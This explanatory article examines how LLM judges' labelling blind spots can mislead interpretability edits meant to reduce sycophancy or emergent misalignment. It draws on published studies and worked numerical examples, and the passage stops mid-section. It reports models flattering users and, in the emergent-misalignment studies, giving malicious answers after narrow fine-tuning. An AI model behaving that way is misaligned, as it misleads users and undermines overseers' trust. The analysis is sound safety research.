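# Risks of Editing a Model's Internals on Another Model's Judgments

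## What does it mean to edit a model on another model's judgment?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set through training. To change behaviour they dislike, developers usually rewrite the model's instructions or train it further. They can also find the parts inside the model that contribute most to the behaviour and change only those. This requires examples with and without the behaviour, and in much recent work a second language model judges which are which.

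The target model is the model being repaired, and the evaluator model, or judge, is the model that labels or scores its outputs. Editing a model on another model's judgment means letting the judge's labels determine which parts of the target model change, or how much they change. The running example is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) defines it as unwarranted deference to what the user prefers.

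Work on model internals has recently become more practical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described how a team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work to doing research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### Inside the target model

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in:

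new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it, and after the last layer the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can subtract one part's contribution, although all later parts of the model then receive a different input.

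The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. In "Maria said she was late", a head might copy information about "Maria" to the position of "she". The feed-forward output comes from neurons, which process each token separately. In the simplest design, a neuron compares the residual stream with a fixed vector. The closeness of the match determines a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a second fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

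Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, whereas its weights stay the same from one text to the next. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot understand activations in raw form. Researchers therefore use tools to interpret them, and two of these tools are common in editing work.

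A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. The researcher records activations for answers with known labels, say flattering and not flattering, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. If the flattering answers in a sample happen to be longer, a probe can also predict the label accurately by detecting length instead of flattery.

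A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret and risky to change. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to address this problem. It learns to approximate a vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a list typically 16 to 128 times as long as the vector. Each entry is called an SAE latent and ideally corresponds to something a person can name. The approximation loses some of the original activity.

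Researchers now disagree about whether this detour is necessary. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread its early evidence of tangled neurons and that most neurons can be understood as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons, chosen without any extra training, could be used to steer several open models about as well as trained methods. The problems with judges arise whichever unit a researcher picks, so "component" here means any neuron, attention head, SAE latent or direction in activation space.

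### Four kinds of edit

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, the difference of means. The vector *v* is the average of the activations over answers that show the behaviour, minus the average over answers that don't. At one layer, the activations *h* are then replaced with *h* + α*v*. The multiplier α is the edit strength, and typically +1 brings the behaviour on and −1 removes it.

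For example, with only two numbers per vector, if flattering answers average (5, 2) and the others average (1, 2), then *v* is (4, 0). Steering with α = −1 moves an answer in progress from (4, 3) to (0, 3), changing only the first number. In a real model, *v* has thousands of entries, few of them exactly zero, and everything that differed between the two sets of answers affects it to some degree.

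A researcher can also scale individual components, multiplying their activations by a chosen number as the model runs. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), doubling the activations of 10 neurons in Qwen3-4B raised the number of false premises it corrected from 22 to 36, out of 50 prompts that weren't used to choose the neurons. Ablation is the extreme case, in which the researcher sets a component's activation to zero or to its average value.

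The third kind of edit changes the weights directly, without further training. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference of means to calculate small changes to the weights of particular heads and neurons, strengthening some and weakening others. The edited model then runs like an ordinary model.

Fine-tuning only selected neurons does involve training. Ordinary training calculates a correction for every weight at every step. O'Brien and colleagues set those corrections to zero except at the neurons they selected, about 3% of the feed-forward neurons in the layers they worked on, so training changes only those neurons.

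Steering and run-time scaling are easy to reverse because they leave the weights unchanged, so the researcher can switch them off. Changes to the weights, whether made by calculation or by fine-tuning, persist and are included in every copy of the edited model. The safe way to undo them is to restore a saved copy of the original. Sometimes this is the only way, because an edit that removes a direction from the weights entirely also removes the information needed to put it back.

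An edit can remain in a model's weights and still lose its effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built a preference for short answers into the weights of five models, which cut average length from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data. Three of the five stayed brief, but Qwen3-14B drifted most of the way back, and SOLAR-10.7B returned to 128.2 tokens, slightly above where it had started. Yet across all their experiments, including those on a second behaviour, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit's change to the weights. Someone who inspected only the weights would therefore have concluded that the edit was intact, even where the old behaviour had returned.

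### Why a model does the judging

When a question has one right answer, a researcher can grade the target model against an answer key. There is no such key for flattery, because a reply like "This is a strong plan" is flattery only if the plan is weak. Someone has to read both the plan and the reply to tell.

People can do this, but they are slow and expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of one human preference label at about $1 or more and one label from a leading model at under a cent. At those prices, labeling 1,000 answers from each of ten versions of an edit would cost $10,000 or more with people and less than $100 with a judge model. A judge is also simple to use. The researcher writes instructions, supplies the question and the answer, and asks for a label or a score. Lambert thinks most projects don't need to build a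 special judge model, because the leading models have already had extensive training in judging.

The drawbacks of model labels are less obvious than their price. Lambert cites work in which models judged inconsistently and preferred their own answers to those of other models, and offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. The distinction matters a good deal for editing because mistakes in opposite directions cancel as labels accumulate, which reduces noise but not bias. If a judge systematically misjudges a certain kind of output, another 10,000 of its labels will contain the same mistake at the same rate.

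### One edit in five steps

Suppose an assistant comments on business plans. Its developers suspect that it flatters the people who write them, so they decide to edit it. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. The researcher samples answers. The assistant comments on 1,000 plans, and the researcher saves each comment together with the activations behind it. If every plan comes from a nervous first-time founder, the sample may contain none of the flattery that the assistant offers to experienced managers.

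2. A judge labels each comment as flattering or not, and marks 300 of the 1,000 as flattering. The judge may be responding to enthusiasm, and so pass a comment that endorses a hopeless plan in a sober tone.

3. The researcher looks for components that differ between the two groups, and picks the 20 neurons whose average activation is most elevated in the 300 flattering comments. Some of those neurons may only track exclamation marks, which accompany flattery in this sample without causing it.

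4. The researcher edits the target model by halving the activations of those 20 neurons whenever the assistant runs. The same neurons may contribute to ordinary encouragement, in which case the assistant turns curt with people whose plans are good, a side effect that nobody was measuring.

5. The judge scores the result. The edited assistant comments on 1,000 new plans, and the judge marks only 50 comments as flattering. The fall from 30% to 5% looks like a success, but any mistake the judge made in the second step it can make again here.

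Published methods vary these steps, and some use the judge at only one of them, but the outline is common enough to reason with.

### When the same judge guides and grades

Suppose the judge has the blind spot from the second step, so that it catches all of the gushing flattery and none of the sober kind. Before the edit, a careful human reader would have found 400 flattering comments, the 300 the judge marked and 100 more that calmly approved of bad plans. At least two different outcomes fit the judge's final score.

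| Comments out of 1,000 | Before the edit | After: less flattery | After: only a calmer tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing flattery | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Sober flattery | 100 | 100 | 350 |
| All flattery | 400 | 150 | 400 |
| Marked by the judge | 300 | 50 | 50 |

The edit removed more than half of the flattery in one outcome and none in the other, where the assistant now approves of the same bad plans in a measured tone. The bottom row is the same for both outcomes. An error that affects both the choice of edit and the final test does not show up in the score, and this is the central difficulty of editing a model on another model's judgment.

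The bad outcome is also plausible, because one in seven of the 700 comments that the judge passed was sober flattery. The researcher chose neurons that distinguish the gushing comments from those 700, then turned those neurons down. This pushes new comments towards resembling the 700, including the sober flattery.

Measuring the judge's error before the edit would not let the researcher correct the final count, because the edit changed the mix of flattery and the judge's sensitivity changed with it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a judge catches. Before the edit it was 300 of 400, or 75%. Dividing the final count of 50 by 0.75 gives an estimate of about 67 flattering comments, but the true number is 150 in one outcome and 400 in the other. The judge's sensitivity after the edit is therefore 33% in the first outcome and 12.5% in the second.

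*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a closely related problem called circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to select what they will look at and then to test it. The standard protection is to test on fresh data, and our researcher did so by using 1,000 new plans in the final step. Fresh plans guard against an edit that suits only the original sample, but the same judge still assessed every new comment. Only evidence from outside that judge, such as a human reading of the comments it passed, could show which of the two outcomes had occurred.

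Random mistakes are less troublesome. If the judge had mislabelled one comment in ten at random, the wrong labels in the second step would have made the choice of neurons less precise, and new random mistakes in the fifth would have made a good edit look somewhat weaker than it was. The mistakes would not have tended to favour a calmer tone. With the blind spot, the researcher could run the final test on 100,000 plans, get 5% again with a very narrow margin of error, and be no closer to knowing which column of the table describes the assistant.

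## Where does the evaluator's judgment enter the editing process?

In the business-plan example, the judge labelled comments before the edit and scored new ones afterwards. Researchers also use judges to throw out unclear examples, choose between components and decide how strong an edit should be. A verdict has more influence at some of these points than at others, which is easiest to see by following published methods step by step.

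### Labels that choose neurons

O'Brien and colleagues tried to find the neurons behind flattery in two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and to retrain only those neurons. They took questions from public collections and used a language model to write a second version of each in which the user holds a false belief. Google's Gemini then answered both versions. Answers to the original questions were meant to be honest and answers to the rewritten ones flattering, and a judge model checked whether they were. The label therefore came from the version of the question, and the judge could only confirm or reject it. O'Brien and colleagues don't name the judge or report how often it agreed with people.

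Next, the researchers recorded the target model's activations on about 1,200 of these examples, in nine layers of the smaller model and eleven of the larger. They converted the activations into SAE latents, kept each latent's highest value over the text, and trained a probe to predict the label from these values. They then mapped the probe's weights from latents back to neurons, which gave every neuron a score. They selected the highest-scoring neurons that together made up 20% of the total score, which came to 3.2% of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger. Finally, they fine-tuned those neurons so that the model would give the honest answers to reworded versions of the pressured questions.

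The pairs that passed the judge determined which neurons would change, and the honest answers in those pairs became the text those neurons were trained to produce. If the judge passed a subtly flattering answer as honest, the mistake would affect both the choice of neurons and their training.

Even with a perfect judge, a problem would remain because the two kinds of answer follow different questions. In one published pair, about the German Expressionist group Die Brücke, the plain question has nine words, while the pressured version has 46 and mentions an expert panel that has "unanimously identified Impressionist painters as the answer". A probe could tell these examples apart by the mention of a panel or the length of the question, without detecting any flattery. (The highest value over a longer text also tends to be higher, because there are more chances for a high one.) A model that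 resists pressure also has to register it, so the neurons that respond to pressure are not necessarily the ones that produce flattering answers. A cleaner comparison would put the same pressured question before a flattering answer and an honest one. O'Brien and colleagues already had pressured questions with honest answers in their fine-tuning data.

The accidental cue can be stranger than length. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a search for single latents that could classify texts. The best latent for recognising headlines from the Obama administration scored 0.782, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it responds to strings of numbers.

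The results for the edited models are mixed. In the table, a higher number means more flattery in every row.

| Test | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about language research (NLP) | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy questions (PHIL) | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Political questions (POLI) | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| Open-ended questions, flattering cases | 37.0% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
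| Siding with the user over a friend | −0.28 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| Favouring an idea because it is the user's | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

O'Brien and colleagues write that the preference for flattering answers fell on the first four tests, but their own figures show that it rose on the political questions in both models. On the open-ended questions, it stayed the same in the smaller model and rose in the larger one by only three questions out of 27. Acceptance of delusional statements also rose in both models. Still, the method did more than its rivals on some tests. For example, an earlier technique that retrains 48 attention heads left the larger model's philosophy score at 99.3%.

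The two scores of 50% are the main result, but they are hard to interpret. In these tests the model chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. A model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree about half the time, provided the users in the test hold each opinion equally often. But a damaged model that picked answers at random would also score 50%. So would a model that always picked the first option, if the agreeing answer was listed first in half of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues don't state how they ordered the options.

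Repeating each question with the options swapped and the user's opinion reversed would separate these cases. A model with its own view gives the same answer every time, a random one changes its answer about half the time, and a model stuck on the first option changes it whenever the order changes. A test of general ability, such as arithmetic or factual questions, would also help, but O'Brien and colleagues report none. They did penalize departures from the original model's outputs during training, which may have limited the damage. They also warn that when so few neurons are trained, it is easy to go too far and make the model forget what it knew. The political score of 79.6% suggests that the smaller model wasn't guessing on everything, but this isn't reassuring, because the score reflects more flattery.

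The two-choice tests need no judge, since anyone can count how often the model picked each option. This is a strength of the design because the tests could still reveal the consequences if the judge's mistakes led to a poor choice of neurons.

It also helps to test an edit on data that is progressively less similar to the data that guided it. *Perturbation Probing*, in which doubling ten neurons made Qwen3-4B correct more false premises, includes three such tests. On the 16 prompts that had helped to choose the neurons, the success rate rose by 32 percentage points, from 9 to 14 correct. It rose by 28 points on new prompts of the same kind and by 14 points on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions. Testing only on the original 16 prompts would therefore have given an estimate more than twice the gain on TruthfulQA.

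### Scores that choose latents

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI gave the judge a larger role in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied an effect of fine-tuning in which GPT-4o, after learning to give bad advice on one subject, such as car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find the SAE latents responsible, they narrowed down 2.1 million candidates as follows.

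1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. This ranking needs no judge.

2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at the same strength. A GPT-4o judge graded the answers from 1 to 5 for malice, counting 4 and 5 as misaligned, and the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment went through.

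3. For each of the 40 they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which the judge found no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

4. They compared the misalignment scores at those strengths and settled on ten latents.

They probably used a model because of the number of answers to judge. Even with just one answer per prompt, the second step involves 44,000 answers and the third another 26,400.

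In the third step, the judge's assessment of incoherence limits how strongly each latent can be steered, and stronger steering usually produces a higher score in the fourth step. If the judge mistakes an unusual style for incoherence, it might stop one latent at a strength of 0.30 while another reaches 0.60, and the first would then look like the weaker cause. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, avoided this by using the same strength for every latent, so the judge still determined which latent scored best but no longer set the strengths. The post examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most after the bad training. Restoring one of them, linked to the tone of a helpful explanation, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherence also stayed below 1%.

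The grading instructions also excluded some answers. Wang and colleagues had noticed that many answers flagged as misaligned were jokes, nonsense, refusals or replies to some other question, so they discarded these and resampled until they had valid ones. This is sensible, but it changes what the score means. If half of a model's answers are satirical and a tenth are malicious, the score after resampling is 20% instead of 10%. The line between a dark joke and a malicious suggestion matters a good deal here because several of the ten latents related to sarcasm.

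Wang and colleagues checked the judge by reading a sample of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned, and they confirmed that most deserved their scores. This guards against false alarms, but it can't reveal malicious answers that the judge missed, because those have low scores.

The first step, which didn't use the judge, offers some reassurance. When the researchers ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the four latents that steered misalignment most strongly still came in the top 100 of 2.1 million. The judge therefore seems to have chosen among latents that the training had affected. This result doesn't show whether it chose the right ones, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well a method without the evaluation would choose from that group.

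### Attribution, and a latent that came first twice

A latent can become more active without causing anything, and the method above also needs a "before" model for comparison. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried to avoid both limitations by estimating how much each latent contributes to a particular answer.

They start with a prompt to which the same model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly. For the bad answer, they ask how much less likely it would become if one latent's contribution went back to its average level. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of about 2 million latents, so they estimate it with a formula:

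δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *d* is the latent's direction, *a* is the vector of activations at one token of the prompt, and *ā* is the average of such vectors over many prompts. The second bracket is how far the activations at that token are above average along *d*. The vector *g* gives the rate at which the answer's log-loss, which is higher for less likely answers, changes as the activations change. A latent gets a high δ if it is unusually active and increasing it makes the answer more likely.

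Suppose the activations measure 3 along the latent's direction, the average is 1, and the slope for the bad answer is −0.2. Then δ is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so returning the latent to its average would raise the bad answer's log-loss by about 0.4, making that answer about a third less likely. If the slope for the good answer is +0.1, its δ is −0.2, and the difference between the two answers is 0.6. The researchers average δ over the tokens of the prompt, then average this difference over all pairs of answers. The formula treats the slope as constant, so the estimate is poor where the slope changes a lot between the current level and the average.

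Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so they share the activations in the formula and differ only in the slopes. This removes the problem that O'Brien and colleagues had with mismatched questions. It also means that swapping the "good" and "bad" labels on a pair would reverse the sign of every latent's score for that pair. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't state who or what sorted the answers.

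They applied the method to two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become malicious more broadly. It supplied 35 pairs. The second, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, supplied 148. For each model, they steered with each of the 100 latents that had the largest difference and had the new answers graded. GPT-5 graded the first model's answers, using the instructions from Wang and colleagues. They don't identify the grader or its instructions for the second model.

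The top 100 latents by attribution included more that changed the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The charts also show the typical effect of randomly chosen latents as a grey band, and many of the selected latents exceeded it. This comparison is useful, although the researchers give no numbers for the band.

Surprisingly, the same latent had the largest effect of any tested in both studies. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the steered answers as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", and the researchers named the latent the "provocative" feature.

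The models, prompts and pairs were different, and the slopes in the formula come from the target model, not from a judge. The two problems may share a cause, since a general readiness to say extreme things could plausibly lead a model both to recommend violence and to tell a user that their worst idea is brilliant. If so, turning down one latent might help with both.

The other possibility is that the graders share a habit. In both studies, they may have tended to label the more dramatic answer "bad". The method would then find a latent for drama each time, and a grader with the same habit wouldn't expose the mistake in the steering test, much as with the gushing and sober flattery in the business-plan example.

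The two explanations don't apply equally well to both studies. The grading instructions for misalignment explicitly include endorsing violence and illegal acts, and the steered answers often contained violent rhetoric, so the first result probably reflects a real change for the worse. I would be more cautious about the second result, because validation is easier to recognise when it is emphatic and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the instructions for grading it. A direct test would be to rewrite all the answers in the same flat tone, have people sort them, and repeat the calculation using the original answers with the new labels. If the latent still came first in both studies, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

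### A model that votes on components

In the methods described so far, judges assess what a model writes. A judge can also examine the model's components and decide which to remove.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated a technique called SHIFT in this way. SHIFT removes a misleading cue from a classifier that works on a language model's activations. Suppose the classifier is meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier will learn to rely partly on gender. In the original version of SHIFT, a person inspects the latents the classifier relies on and deletes those unrelated to profession.

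Karvonen and colleagues gave this task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, Claude received five passages that activate it and the five words it most promotes, then rated how related the latent was to each concept from 0 to 4. They noticed that Claude often gave a 0 to related latents, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related. SHIFT deletes the latents unrelated to the profession, so a false 0 removes information that the classifier needs.

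To check the ratings, they labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at the disagreements and adjusted the instructions. Agreement after that was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, 0.44 corresponds to agreeing on 72% of cases and 0.58 to agreeing on 79%. Karvonen and colleagues set 0.4 as the minimum. These values probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers seem to have measured it on the same examples they used to improve the instructions.

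This case differs from the OpenAI studies in its final test. Everyone in the biographies has a known profession, so the researchers can measure whether the classifier improved without consulting Claude. If Claude had chosen the wrong latents, the classifier would have been visibly worse. In one experiment with Pythia-70M, a very small model, the best autoencoder raised accuracy on profession from 72% to 91% and lowered accuracy on gender from 77% to 52%, which is close to chance.

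Because the answers were known, Karvonen and colleagues could also check whether the judge was needed at all. They were comparing autoencoders, and they scored each one with and without Claude's filter. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81, so an autoencoder that did well with the filter usually did well without it. That may be because the filter changed little, so the correlation doesn't show that Claude's votes were right. They also trained a probe to detect gender directly and deleted the latents that contributed most to it. This calculation takes seconds, and Claude judged most of the latents found this way to be interpretable.

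The following year, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) dropped the judge from this task in *SAEBench*, a larger set of tests for autoencoders. They saw no reason to accept "the cost and potential biases" of a judge, because checks by people and by a model had indicated that the probe's choices matched the intended concepts. They kept a judge for a different test, in which a model describes what a latent responds to.

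The probe could replace the judge because the biographies already came with gender labels. Developers who want to reduce flattery can't simply do the same, because without trustworthy labels for flattery, they will often need a judge to label the probe's training data.

A judge that votes on components can also favour a narrow kind of component. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used a judge to assess latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The judge strongly favoured latents that always respond to the same amino acid. A simple filter for that property was better at finding latents the judge would approve than the paper's more elaborate method. Jedryszek and Crook aren't sure whether the filter is a good rule of thumb or only reveals a limitation of the judge. The comparison is worth making in other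 projects, because a crude rule that reproduces most of a judge's choices gives a fair idea of what the judge selects for.

### Thresholds that decide what goes into an average

The last method appears to give the judge the smallest role. A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait, which researchers compute as a difference of means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses these vectors to study how evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour develop in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training.

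For each trait, the researchers wrote descriptions of a character with the trait and of one with the opposite trait, then had the model continue the text. GPT-4.1-mini gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 100, one for showing the intended trait and one for coherence. The averages for the two characters included only continuations that scored above 50 on both.

As with O'Brien and colleagues' pairs, the prompt determines which side an example belongs to. The judge can only remove examples, but it can remove most of them. The researchers tried three ways of making the text evil: a description of the character, a short story and a dialogue. Of the pairs in each format, 72% passed for the description, 28% for the story and 14% for the dialogue, so if each format starts with 100 pairs, the dialogue vector comes from 14 of them.

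A filter can also change a vector's meaning. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and half of the evil answers are blatant, with activations of (6, 0), while half are subtle, with (2, 4). If the harmless answers average (0, 0), the vector should be (4, 2). Now suppose the judge gives the blatant answers 90 and the subtle ones 45. The subtle answers fall below the threshold and are dropped, so the vector becomes (6, 0). Steering with it doesn't change the second number, which is where the subtle answers differ most from the harmless ones. The filter also gives an answer that scores 51 the same weight as one that scores 95.

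Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked the judge against two people and found 91% agreement with each. However, they used only pairs in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70, so the comparison is weak evidence of agreement on answers near 50, which are the hardest to filter. They also randomly reassigned the labels of the retained answers and recomputed the vectors. The vectors from random labels had almost no effect, while the original vectors had effects three to ten times as large, so the result depended on how the answers were labeled.

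The researchers' most informative check was to repeat the extraction with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company. They compared the new vectors with the originals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was at least 0.93 for every trait. By contrast, the vectors for the evil trait from the three text formats had similarities below 0.5 with one another, so how the researchers wrote the prompts mattered far more than which model did the filtering.

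This is good evidence that one judge's quirks had little effect on the vectors, but weaker evidence against a blind spot that both judges share. In the example above, a second judge that also scored subtle answers below 50 would produce the same vector, (6, 0), and the similarity would be 1.

The choice of judge mattered more at the end, when the model that had filtered the examples also scored the steered answers. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the dialogue vector was the least effective of the three at producing evil text, raising the average score by 9.9 points compared with 12.8 for the description vector. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was the most effective, with an average score of 21.0 compared with 15.9, so a researcher choosing the best vector would have chosen differently with each judge. The scores varied a lot from answer to answer, so some of this could be chance. But the two dialogue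 vectors had a similarity of 0.93, which suggests that the judges differed mainly in how they scored the results.

### Five roles for a judge

These methods give the judge different roles. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge to select latents, tune their strength and score the outcome. In automated SHIFT, Claude voted on latents but did not contribute to the final score. When one judge has more of these roles, there are fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

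| Role | What the verdict decides | Where it occurs | What a blind spot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Which side of the comparison an answer belongs to | The first labels in the business-plan example | Missed cases count as good behaviour, and the edit can move the model towards them |
| Filter | Whether an example counts at all | The check on answer pairs by O'Brien and colleagues; the threshold of 50 used by Moskvoretskii and colleagues | The edit addresses only the forms of the behaviour that the judge recognises |
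| Selector | Which components to change | The cut from 1,000 latents to ten by Wang and colleagues; Claude's ratings in automated SHIFT | The researcher changes components that suit the judge's tastes and overlooks others |
| Tuner of edit strength | How far to push the edit | The 10% limit on incoherent answers set by Wang and colleagues | The edit is too weak, or strong enough to do damage that the judge doesn't notice |
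| Final scorer | Whether the edit worked | GPT-5's grades for Dupre la Tour and Mossing; the steering scores of Moskvoretskii and colleagues | A failed edit passes, or a good one fails |

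## How do labelling errors change what gets edited?

Some of a judge's labelling errors only weaken an edit, and the researcher can compensate by raising the edit strength. Others change what the edit does, which neither more strength nor more data can fix. The number of wrong labels matters less than whether they have something in common. This is easiest to show for a difference of means.

### Errors that shorten the direction

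Suppose a judge has sorted comments into two groups. A share *a* of the comments it labelled flattering are really honest, and a share *b* of those it labelled honest are really flattering. (*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) defines its error rates in the same way, as the share of wrong labels within each labelled group.) Suppose also that the mistakes have nothing to do with the activations once we know the true class, so that the flattering comments the judge missed resemble the ones it caught. If *F* is the average activation over truly flattering comments and *H* the average over honest ones, then

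average of the "flattering" group = (1 − *a*)*F* + *aH*

average of the "honest" group = *bF* + (1 − *b*)*H*

difference = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*F* − *H*)

*An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses the same mixture to show that a classifier based on averages tolerates random label errors. If fewer than half of the pairs have their labels swapped, the direction gets shorter but keeps its angle. Swapping the labels in 20% of pairs makes *a* and *b* both 0.2, which leaves 60% of the length, so the direction (4, 0) from the earlier two-number example becomes (2.4, 0). Swapping half of the pairs reduces the length to zero. Swapping more than half reverses the direction, so an edit meant to reduce flattery would increase it.

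The shares *a* and *b* depend on how common flattery is as well as on the judge's error rates, and either can be much higher than those rates. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of flattering comments and 90% of honest ones. If half of 1,000 comments are flattering, *a* and *b* are both 0.1 and the direction keeps 80% of its length. If only 100 are flattering, the judge correctly labels 90 of them but also labels 90 honest comments as flattering. Half of the "flattering" group is then honest, and the direction keeps about 49% of its length.

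A researcher who suspects that labelling errors have shortened the direction can raise the edit strength, and methods that rescale every direction to a fixed length correct for this automatically. The researcher still needs more data, because the chance differences between the comments in a sample don't shrink along with the direction. At 60% of the length, the researcher needs roughly 2.8 times as many comments (1/0.6²) to estimate the angle equally well.

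*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a classifier to decide how strongly to steer each input. When the researchers added heavy noise to the classifier's training activations, its outputs settled around 0.5, and the method behaved like ordinary steering at about half strength.

Probes don't necessarily share this tolerance. Van Rooyen and colleagues recount Long and Servedio's result that, for any rate of random label flips, however low, one can construct a simple dataset on which logistic regression, a common way to fit a probe, does no better than guessing. The average still classifies the same data correctly. Real activations are less contrived than such a dataset, but we can't assume the formula above holds for a method that selects neurons through a probe.

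### Errors that tilt it

Now let the judge respond to tone as well as flattery. A simple model of the activations is

activation = base + *f*·*u* + *t*·*w*

where *f* is 1 for a flattering comment and 0 otherwise, and *t* is 1 for an enthusiastic comment and 0 otherwise. The vectors *u* and *w* are the shifts that flattery and enthusiasm produce. If everything else averages out between the groups, the difference of means is

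*v* = (difference in share flattering)·*u* + (difference in share enthusiastic)·*w*

Suppose 80% of the comments labelled flattering are flattering and 70% are enthusiastic, against 10% and 30% in the other group. The weights are then 0.7 and 0.4. If *u* and *w* are perpendicular and have length 1, the angle between *v* and *u* is about 30 degrees, because its tangent is 0.4/0.7. More comments labelled by the same judge wouldn't reduce this angle. Strengthening the edit doesn't help either, because subtracting one unit of flattery also subtracts 0.57 units of enthusiasm.

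Even a perfect judge can produce a tilt towards tone if flattering comments really are more enthusiastic than honest ones. In the business-plan example, the assistant wrote 300 enthusiastic flattering comments, 100 sober flattering ones and 600 honest ones. If 140 of the honest comments were also enthusiastic, then 75% of the flattering comments and 23% of the honest ones would be enthusiastic, and perfect labels would give a direction tilted 27 degrees towards tone. The judge in the example missed all the sober flattery, which increases the tilt to 43 degrees. Random mistakes would have multiplied the weights on flattery and tone by the same number, leaving the tilt at 27 degrees.

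*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows the effect in generated images. A language model wrote the contrasting prompts for an "age" direction, and some of them paired a young woman with an old man. Steering an image generator along that direction changed the person's gender as well as their age. The fix was to ask for balanced pairs and use only the words that expressed the concept.

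In an extreme case, the direction captures only the nuisance. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every logic question. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, she is married to herself. They computed a direction from the questions the model got right and wrong, and steering with it raised accuracy on the failed questions to 100%. But accuracy on the questions the model had already mastered fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to most of them.

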